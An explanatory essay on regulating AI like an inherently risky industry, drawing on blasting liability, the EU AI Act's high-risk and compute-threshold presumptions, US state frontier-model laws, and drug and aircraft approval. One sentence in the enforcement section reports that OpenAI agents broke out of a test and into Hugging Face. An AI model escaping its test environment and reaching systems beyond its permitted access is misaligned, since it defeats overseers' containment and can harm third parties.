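# Regulating AI as an inherently risky industry: approval, liability, professional licensing and the presumption of harm

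## What does it mean to treat an industry as inherently risky?

In most industries, a company can sell a new product without prior approval. If the product hurts somebody, the company usually pays only when a court finds that it was careless. Legislators and judges have set stricter rules for medicines, aircraft, weapons and explosives. Companies in those industries must show that a product is safe before they sell it, or hold a licence, or pay for the harm they cause even when they took every reasonable precaution. Regulating artificial intelligence as an inherently risky industry means putting the people who build or use it under rules of this kind.

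In the United States, AI developers mostly do not face such rules. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) finds that ordinary liability for carelessness is the only injury law that clearly applies to them, and calls pre-release regulation "anemic".

### One model, many users

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Until recently, the commercially important models were narrow. One might drive a car and another diagnose disease, but as Ramakrishnan points out, no single narrow model would do both. A general-purpose AI model can perform tasks that different. EU legislators define it in *Article 3*, published by the European Commission, as a model that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into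 many different products. Legal scholars often call these models foundation models, and the most capable ones of their time are frontier models.

The developer trains the model and releases it. The deployer puts it to use in a product, a service or a workplace. (EU law has its own vocabulary: the developer is a "provider", and a company that builds a model into its own product is a "downstream provider".)

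Suppose a developer releases a model. A medical software company builds it into a tool that drafts discharge letters and sells the tool to a hospital. A law firm subscribes to the developer's own chatbot to look up precedents, and a hobbyist uses the same chatbot at home to write control code for a drone. The developer may never have heard of the hospital, the law firm or the hobbyist. The hospital and the law firm are deployers, and they answer to patients and clients. The hobbyist is not a deployer under the EU definition, which excludes personal, non-professional use. If the model often outputs invented facts in a confident tone, a patient may get the wrong dose, the law firm may cite a case that never happened, and the hobbyist's drone may crash through a neighbour's window.

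That spread is awkward for a regulator because safety rules usually start from what a product is for. EU law calls this the "intended purpose", which the provider sets out in its instructions and sales material. But the term applies to finished AI systems, and the definition of a general-purpose model doesn't include a purpose.

### Three meanings of "inherent risk"

People who call AI inherently risky can mean at least three different things, and explosives illustrate all of them.

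One is residual danger, which remains after everyone has taken reasonable care. In March 2021 a blasting company called Warex set off a charge at a limestone quarry in Paoli, Indiana. The drilling report had found no mud seams, the soft deposits that let explosives slip out of position, but there was one. Some of the explosives went off in mid-air and flattened the quarry's asphalt plant, about twenty-five feet from the rock wall. *Cave Quarries, Inc. v. Warex LLC* (Molter, 2024), the Indiana Supreme Court's opinion in the lawsuit that followed, cites the standard explanation for why judges single out blasting, that nobody can predict with certainty how far the consequences of a high explosive will reach. This kind of danger is central to US courts' test for an "abnormally dangerous activity".

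Another reason to treat an industry as inherently risky is hidden danger, which outsiders cannot assess. A truck driver cannot tell by looking at a new explosive how easily it will detonate. Hidden danger depends on the available evidence, so even a quite safe product can have it, and testing can remove it. The economist Steven Shavell made this problem central to the choice between regulation and lawsuits. His *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists four things that should decide that choice: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run.

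Frontier AI companies know far more about their technology than anyone else. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) see this as one reason to use courts, which can judge each case after the event while regulators struggle to keep their rules current, though they would still choose regulation if they could have only one. In the 2026 article, Ramakrishnan stresses that society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models, and that the fear of being sued gives them a reason not to look. The article therefore calls for public bodies or neutral experts with the power to make sure that developers investigate. This second argument seems stronger where nobody yet knows what the danger is, since a court can only weigh evidence that someone has collected.

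The last is use-dependent danger. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of US case law called Restatements, took the view in 1977 that blasting in the middle of a city is abnormally dangerous, but blasting on an uninhabited mountainside is not, even with the same explosive. Molter declined to follow this approach for blasting in Indiana, reasoning that weighing the circumstances case by case is too vague to guide anyone. But the blasting example is a fair description of the problem with general-purpose AI, because the same model is used in hospitals and by hobbyists at home.

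The distinction matters because different kinds of risk need different remedies. Tests can expose hidden danger but do nothing about a risk that remains even with perfect care. Rules for hospitals can address a danger that arises there, but will not help if the model is dangerous wherever it runs.

### Rules before the harm and rules after it

Ex ante regulation applies before anything has gone wrong. The Maine Legislature's *38 MRS Section 490 Z* prohibits blasting at night or more than four times a day, and lowers the permitted noise from 129 decibels for a single daily blast to 123 for four. A company that sets off a fifth blast in a day has broken the law even if nobody is hurt.

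Ex post rules respond to harm that has already happened. They are mainly tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, and the default standard is negligence. To win in negligence, the owner of the Paoli quarry had to prove that Warex owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable level of care, and caused the damage by doing so. The evidence on whether Warex had been careful enough was mixed. Warex had been using a series of small blasts near the plant, which its blaster considered safer, but the quarry questioned the expense and the two sides agreed on one large blast. Under negligence, if Warex took all reasonable precautions, the quarry bears its own loss.

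Under strict liability, a defendant is liable however careful it was. If the explosion had wrecked a house next door, the neighbour would have had to prove only that the blast caused the damage. Indiana courts have given neighbours and bystanders this protection for almost 150 years. Molter kept that rule but refused to extend it to the quarry, because a customer orders the blast, profits from it, and can bargain over price and insurance in advance. By the same reasoning, a hospital that buys an AI tool would have a weaker claim to strict liability than a stranger injured by the tool.

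Product liability concerns defective goods. If a detonator with a manufacturing fault had caused the harm at Paoli, the claim would be against the company that made or sold it. Under the Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 14, Chapter 10. Liability*, a seller is liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if it took "all possible care", and the victim need not have bought the product. But the product must be defective, and dynamite that explodes as intended is not. van der Merwe and colleagues also warn against calling the whole field strict, because it mixes strict standards with others that resemble negligence, and the mixture varies from state to state. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled whether software is a "product".

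*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) gives an economic reason for making even a careful company pay for the harm it causes. Let *x* be what a company spends on care each time it carries out an activity, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm if one happens. The full cost to society each time is *x* + *p(x)h*. Strict liability and negligence both give the company an incentive to take the best level of care. But under negligence, a company that takes due care pays only *x*, and its victims bear the expected harm, *p(x)h*.

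Suppose a quarry blast needs $2,000 of precautions and still carries a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $1,000, so the true cost is $3,000. If the blast is worth $2,500 to the quarry company, the company will go ahead under negligence, because it counts only the $2,000 for precautions. Under strict liability it counts the full $3,000 and does not blast. Strict liability therefore affects how often people do a dangerous thing as well as how carefully they do it. Shavell (2018) notes that it adds much less where due care already removes the danger.

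### The ladder of defaults

Regulators and courts can start from any of five positions about an activity. Each position determines who must provide evidence (the burden of proof), and therefore who loses when the evidence is unclear. Evidence about a new technology is usually unclear, so the starting position may decide the outcome.

| Default | Who must bring evidence | If the evidence is unclear |
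|---|---|---|
| Lawful until shown harmful | Whoever wants to restrict the activity | It continues without special duties |
| Lawful with duties of care | The victim, or the authority alleging a breach | It continues, and victims bear their own losses |
| Presumed dangerous, but rebuttable | The company that wants to escape the presumption | The restrictions apply |
| Forbidden without a licence | The applicant | The applicant may not proceed |
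| Banned | Nobody, since no evidence in an individual case will help | The ban stands until lawmakers change it |

Hardly any activity that risks physical injury is merely "lawful until shown harmful", because everyone already owes a duty of reasonable care. But that duty covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was negligent. Under existing negligence doctrine, the customer would probably recover nothing from the developer.

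Duties of care can be general or specific. The Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 17, §2791. Blasting; notice* requires people who blast rock to give warning before each explosion and to stop at sunset, but it does not require them to prove in advance that the blast will be safe.

US federal rules for transporting explosives presume that an explosive is new, and needs fresh approval, if the manufacturer changes the formula or process in a way that alters any of its properties. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption only if an authorised examining agency confirms in writing that the hazards are not significantly different, according to *New explosives* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The EU's AI Act has a similar presumption for the most capable general-purpose models. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that developers of these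 models can submit arguments that their model poses no systemic risk.

A licence is only the first requirement for a truly new explosive. With limited exceptions, nobody may transport it until officials have approved it. The manufacturer has to disclose the range of ingredients and submit the explosive to an examiner with at least ten years' experience, who may not make or sell explosives or depend financially on anyone who does. Under certain conditions, an owner may drive an unapproved explosive to a testing range, but the eCFR excludes some explosives that are forbidden altogether.

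The controls on a product can also change over time. Manufacturers of ordinary rifle and pistol cartridges could already classify their own products, and PHMSA, the US agency that regulates the transport of dangerous goods, extended self-classification to some other explosives in *Hazardous Materials Streamlining Requirements for the Approval of Certain Energetic Materials* (2026). Officials can also tighten or relax a classification when experience shows that a hazard is greater or smaller than tests suggested. Strict initial rules for AI could likewise be relaxed later, provided that somebody decided what evidence would justify it.

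### Why strict liability is not a presumption

Strict liability differs in kind from a presumption of harm, although writers often discuss it as a severe form of one. A rebuttable presumption of carelessness shifts the burden of proof, so a defendant who proves that it was careful wins, but under strict liability that proof is no defense. The model jury instruction in the Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities* makes a blaster liable "regardless of the amount of care used".

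Under strict liability, the victim must still prove that the activity caused the harm. Maine's highest court adopted strict liability in a case brought by the Dyer family (reproduced on Open Casebook), but it sent the case back to the trial court because the parties still disagreed about whether the blasting had damaged the Dyers' property.

Strict liability permits blasting but makes the blaster pay for the harm it causes. In an earlier case that Molter quotes, the Indiana judges wrote that "Blasting operations are dangerous and must pay their own way." They saw the great usefulness of blasting as a reason for the rule, since a valuable business can recover the cost of accidents through its prices instead of leaving it with the neighbours.

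Strict liability can therefore be combined with almost any of the defaults. Blasters in Indiana, for example, need a licence and are also strictly liable to bystanders. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, so a licence does not usually protect its holder from a negligence claim either.

### Licences for products, firms, persons and exports

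"Licensing AI" is an ambiguous phrase, because a licence can attach to four different things. The explosives trade uses all four.

A product licence covers the product itself. When officials approve a new explosive, they give it an identifying number, and the approval applies to a particular composition within stated tolerances.

A firm licence covers a business. The federal explosives bureau, ATF, issues one to companies that import, manufacture or deal in explosives, and the U.S. Code's *Unlawful acts* makes it illegal to run such a business without one. ATF issues a separate permit to companies that only acquire and use explosives.

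A personal licence certifies an individual's competence. The Indiana Department of Homeland Security's *Regulated Explosives Use* describes one for the blaster who supervises loading and firing, and another for the operator who employs that blaster. Applicants without an existing licence must score at least 70% in an exam, and licences expire after three years. The burden is on the applicant here too, as the department's *Application for Regulated Explosive Use Blaster License* (2006) calls for evidence of at least a year's experience.

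An export licence depends on the item and its destination. Under a Commerce Department rule, the State Department licenses exports of military explosive devices, while many commercial explosive charges fall under a separate, less restrictive list.

A product licence for AI would cover a model, and a firm licence would cover the company that trains it. A personal licence could cover the engineers who build the model or the doctors and lawyers who rely on it, and an export licence could cover the model or the chips that run it. These licences would reach different people. Licensed doctors and lawyers already stand between the model and the patient or client. The hobbyist with the drone uses the model directly, so a regulator worried about the hobbyist would have to act on the model or its developer.

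## Which laws already presume that some AI is dangerous?

The European Union's AI Act presumes that certain uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, are dangerous, and that the most capable general-purpose models are too. American states have mostly chosen lighter rules. Colorado passed a law much like the European rules on uses, but repealed it before it took effect.

### Uses that are high-risk by default

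*Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, sets out two ways a system can be classed as "high-risk". The first applies if the system is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU safety law already requires an outside body to check, as it does for many medical devices. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces as amended in July 2026.

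Annex III covers eight areas. It includes employment software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and education software that decides admissions, marks work or monitors exams for cheating. It covers credit scoring but not fraud detection. It also covers police tools that assess the reliability of evidence or the risk that somebody will reoffend. The other areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, migration, and courts and elections.

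Annex III is narrower than it sounds. It doesn't include software that drafts a hospital's discharge letters, though that software could be high-risk as a medical device. The entry on justice covers tools intended for judges and for dispute resolution outside court, so it doesn't apply to a law firm that looks up precedents with a chatbot. A hobbyist who uses the same chatbot to write code for a drone is also outside the list.

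Software sold to rank job applicants by their CVs counts as high-risk because of that purpose, and nobody has to show that it has ever harmed an applicant.

The company can avoid the high-risk classification under Article 6(3) if its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. Four kinds of system qualify. The first performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format. The second improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a job advertisement. The third looks for unusual patterns in past human decisions and does not replace those decisions without proper human review. The fourth does preparatory work, such as translating an applicant's certificates.

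The CV-ranking company cannot use any of these exemptions, because its software profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will work or whether they will repay a loan. A system on the Annex III list that does this is always high-risk. Without this rule, a provider could call almost any score "preparatory" because a recruiter makes the final decision, even though a recruiter with 500 applications may never open the lowest-ranked ones. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as something the Act requires of high-risk systems, and it has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. The Commission was supposed to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but in May they were still a draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex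 III* (2026).

A provider decides for itself whether it qualifies for an exemption. If it decides that it does, it must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, register the system, and show the paperwork to national authorities if they ask. This is a much weaker test than the one for changed explosives in the United States, where an outside examiner must agree with the manufacturer.

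### The duties, and who checks them

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, train it on data that meet quality criteria, and document how it complies. The system must keep logs, allow for human oversight, and be adequately accurate and secure against attack. After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents. The CV-ranking company, for example, would have to check its data for bias. The Act lets it process sensitive information such as applicants' ethnicity, under strict safeguards, if it cannot detect the bias any other way.

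No outsider checks most of these systems before they are sold. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas assess their own compliance, a procedure the Act calls "internal control". In the eighth area, biometrics (which includes face-recognition software), providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied official technical standards or, where the Commission has issued them, common specifications. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to test products. AI in medical devices and similar products goes through the checks the product already needs, with the AI requirements added.

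The Commission can extend outside checks to the other seven areas without new legislation, but it must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. For now, an Annex III listing mostly requires a company to produce evidence of safety and keep it on file, and the authorities might not read it until something has gone wrong.

General-purpose AI fits awkwardly into this scheme. An employer that pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a ranking changes the chatbot's purpose, which can make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that go with it. The chatbot's developer must then help, for instance by disclosing known limitations. But according to the amended Article 25 in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the developer need not help if it has clearly specified that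 customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer with a provider's duties and little of the information it needs to fulfil them. A separate rule requires a written agreement about information when a supplier's model becomes part of a high-risk system, but that is more useful to a software company that builds on a model by arrangement than to an employer using an ordinary chatbot.

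### The 10^25 presumption

The Act classifies general-purpose models by their capabilities rather than their intended purpose. A model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", roughly those of the most advanced models of the day. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has these capabilities once its developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, a limit known as a compute threshold.

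A developer can estimate the figure in advance from the size of the model and the amount of training text. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and developers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, the total is

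6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

This model would cross the threshold a little over a quarter of the way through its training. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission would normally hear about the model long before anyone could use the finished version.

The developer may contest the classification in the same notification. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The classification stands if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, so the developer loses when the evidence is unclear. Unlike the CV-ranking company, it can't decide the matter for itself. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission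 publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's guidelines tie the argument to the model's capabilities. On that reading, a developer would do better to show that its model is unusually weak for the computation used to train it than to show that it has good safeguards.

As of early December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have rebutted the presumption. One may have done so without the public knowing, since Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models but not the arguments it receives.

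A developer whose model falls under the presumption must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it does not need permission to release it. The presumption is therefore much milder than a licensing rule, or than the "unlawfulness by default" that the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale have proposed. It also does not give injured people a right to compensation, which they must seek under other laws such as the EU's Product Liability Directive.

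### What applies now

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

| EU rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
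| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company developing a CV-ranking tool therefore has a reason to release it before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes after that.

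In the recitals to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council blame the delay on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up their own authorities. The second problem was serious. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Critics could fairly reply that a presumption of danger is worth little if the companies it covers can wait until the regulator is ready. But without standards, a provider of biometric software could not have assessed itself and would have had to find a notified body in countries that had barely begun to authorise any.

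Since August the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models and restrict their access to the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of the developers.

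The office is small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, 高 reported. The episode suggests that classifying a model as a systemic risk does not by itself give the regulator much information about what the model is doing.

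### The American states

California, New York and Illinois have also singled out frontier models, but their laws mainly require developers to publish how they manage risk. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's law takes effect the same day. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits Illinois added.

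New York defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the insurance publisher IRMI notes. That is ten times the European threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model would be presumed to pose a systemic risk under EU law, but it would fall outside New York's definition unless its developer trained it on about 42 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

The state laws focus on catastrophic risk. The Illinois bill, as published by the General Assembly, defines this to include a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Leading developers must publish a framework explaining how they will manage such risks and, from 2028, undergo an annual independent audit. The audit requirement goes significantly further than the other two states' laws, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois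 Enacts AI Safety Law*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports that the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In Illinois, the developer writes the standard it is audited against, so a developer that promises little will find it easy to pass. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards". The laws are still useful because a company that has published a promise can be caught breaking it. But they are closer to ordinary duties of care, with the developer filling in most of the details, and they don't presume that a frontier model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise.

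Colorado's 2024 act, which was closer to Annex III, imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI and required yearly impact assessments. Lawmakers replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the replacement, called the 2024 act "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

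The new act drops the duty of care and the assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It retains disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives a start date of 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. Colorado still covers many of the same kinds of decisions as the EU, but its law no longer presumes that a system making them needs special care.

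### Crude but predictable

The main objection to compute thresholds is that the amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough indicator of what it can do. If better training methods let a developer match the 400-billion-parameter model with a quarter of the computation, the new model would need 0.9 × 10^25 operations and fall below the European threshold despite being just as capable. In its published answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission acknowledges that models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or through "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Developers can add scaffolding after training without changing the count of training operations.

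The threshold can also cover too many models. As computation gets cheaper, more developers will train models that pass 10^25 but are no longer near the frontier. Article 51 obliges the Commission to update the figure when necessary, but it was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that a developer knows before training starts whether a model will cross one. Capability tests cannot be run until the model exists, and experts may disagree about what the results mean. The Indiana Supreme Court preferred a single rule for all blasting for much the same reason.

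That reply seems persuasive for a threshold used only to decide whom the regulator should question. Under the EU rules, mistakes in either direction can be corrected, because a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The same threshold would be much harder to defend if crossing it meant a ban, or if staying below it gave a developer immunity. Designation also depends on someone noticing the smaller model, which would be difficult for 36 people.

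Lists of uses are predictable too, since a company that sells CV-ranking software can read Annex III of the EU AI Act and see that its product is listed. But omissions from a list are harder to fix. The Commission can add new uses only within the eight existing areas. If chatbots sold as companions for lonely teenagers turned out to be harmful, the Commission could not add them, because companionship belongs to none of the eight, and lawmakers would have to amend the Act.

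Under the Omnibus, since 2 December 2026, nobody may market an AI system in the EU that is intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems intended for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not built in "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This suits general-purpose AI better than Annex III does, because a provider cannot avoid the ban by describing its product as something else. But the ban is also less predictable. A company can check whether a use such as hiring is on Annex III's list, but the provider of an image generator may not know whether its safeguards are adequate until a regulator or court rules on them.

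## How does approval before sale work for medicines and aircraft, and with what results?

Under the EU's AI Act, most companies that sell high-risk AI will check their own compliance. Drug companies and aircraft manufacturers face a stricter system, approval regulation, in which a public authority must judge the evidence before they may sell a product. The United States has certified aircraft since 1927 and reviewed new drugs since 1938, long enough for researchers to estimate the burdens of approval and the harm it prevents. The US also applies a version of this system to AI in medical devices.

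### A drug's route to market

A company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on people. The application contains the results of animal tests, the drug's composition and a plan for the human trials, according to the Florida Department of Health's *Drug Approval*. The FDA then has 30 days to review it, and the company may begin the trials if the FDA raises no objection in that time, according to Biotility, a University of Florida training programme.

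In Phase 1, researchers usually test a drug on 20 to 80 healthy volunteers to find safe doses and side effects. In Phase 2, they give it to patients, typically no more than about 300, for a first indication of whether it works. In Phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to about 3,000 people, by the FDA's figures. *Clinical Development Success Rates for Investigational Drugs* (Hay, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) found that only about one in ten drugs entering Phase 1 reached the market.

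A company that gets through Phase 3 applies for permission to sell the drug. It has traditionally needed two large controlled trials, though since 1997 the law has let the FDA accept one trial with supporting evidence. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review. Its staff then examine the evidence, check the label's wording and inspect the factory. They either approve the drug or send the company a letter explaining what is wrong. At this stage the FDA's silence no longer counts as permission, so the company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

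According to the FDA's *Drug Approval Process*, reviewers ask whether a drug's benefits outweigh its known risks. The answer depends on what the drug is for. In 1987 the FDA approved AZT, a failed cancer drug from the 1960s, as a treatment for AIDS. In a trial of 282 patients, 19 patients taking the placebo died, compared with one taking AZT. About a fifth of the patients taking AZT needed repeated blood transfusions because the drug damaged their bone marrow, a side effect no regulator would accept in a headache pill.

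The label therefore states the approved use, and the company may promote the drug only for that use. Doctors may still prescribe it for something else, so even with a licensed doctor writing every prescription, approval does not confine a drug to its approved use. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, estimated that 21% of US prescriptions for common drugs were for unapproved uses, and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support.

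Trials also miss rare side effects. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, the chance that nobody in a trial of 3,000 gets it is 0.9999^3000, or about 74%. Once five million people take the drug, about 500 of them will get it. So companies must keep reporting adverse reactions after the launch, and the FDA can demand further studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

Oversight is weaker once a drug is on sale. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because of heart attacks and strokes. Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a memo from a meeting of former officials, academics and doctors, describes a marked drop in the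 FDA's power once a product is on sale. Before then, a company has a strong reason to cooperate because it needs approval to start earning revenue from the product.

### Certifying an aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate for its design from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They agree which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets them, through calculations, laboratory tests and test flights. For large passenger aircraft, any failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets in its guidance as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour.

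That figure comes from some simple arithmetic. When regulators devised it, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems. The regulators assumed about 100 different faults that could each cause a catastrophe, so the allowance for each one was

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

Engineers estimate the chance of an aircraft disaster by multiplying the failure rates of its parts, because testing an aircraft for a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, and a disaster requires two independent sensors to fail in the same hour, the chance in any given hour is 10^-5 × 10^-5, or one in ten billion. The method works because engineers understand how the parts interact. It gives the wrong answer if one fault can disable both sensors, or if somebody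 designs a system in which one sensor failure can cause a disaster.

A production certificate then confirms that the factory can build aircraft to the approved design, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Once the aircraft are flying, airlines must report serious malfunctions, and pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a scheme that NASA has run since 1976. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates accidents. If a design turns out to be unsafe, the FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type.

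### Delegation and the 737 MAX

The FAA leaves much of the checking to manufacturers. Engineers paid by Boeing act as the FAA's representatives and decide whether parts of a Boeing design comply with the rules. By contrast, US law bars examiners of new explosives from depending financially on a manufacturer. Supporters of delegation argue that the FAA could hardly hire enough specialists to check everything itself, and that flying became far safer during the decades when it delegated.

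The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as a modified version of an aircraft from the 1960s, so Boeing mainly had to show that the changes complied. The new model's larger engines altered its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing did not class an MCAS malfunction as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

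On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots lost control and all 189 people on board died. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

In their final report, published in September 2020, investigators for the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to a malfunction of the new MCAS software in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, and none told the FAA. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who represented the FAA,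 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

Delegation explains only part of what went wrong with the MAX. FAA engineers knew about an early version of MCAS, but Boeing later made the software much more powerful, and the engineers did not get full information about the change. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. The agency reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

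In December 2020 Congress tightened the rules by requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and requiring the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because factory workers had not refitted four bolts. Certifying a sound design cannot prevent production errors like this. The FAA responded by capping the number of MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month.

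Flying has still become much safer overall. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, calculated that an airline passenger's risk of death worldwide fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both MAX crashes. It is hard to say how much of this is due to certification, because no major country lets airlines fly uncertified jets, so there is no comparison group. Engines, radar and pilot training also improved. Barnett and Reig Torra also found that the risk was more than 30 times higher in the most dangerous group of countries than in the safest, although airlines in both groups fly many of the same certified models. Maintenance, training and air traffic control must therefore explain much of the difference.

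### What drug approval costs and prevents

Economists have studied drugs more closely, because Congress changed the rules in 1962. Until then, a company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and could sell it if the FDA did not object in time. The 1962 amendments required proof that the drug worked and explicit FDA approval before sale. Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. But the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had already kept thalidomide off the US market under the old safety rule, so the case is poor evidence for the new requirements.

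The economist Sam Peltzman published the classic criticism, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in 1973. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments. The actual number fell from about 40 a year to about 16, a drop that the earlier pattern did not predict. Peltzman then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients, subtracted the money that patients no longer wasted on useless ones, and found a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10% on all drug purchases.

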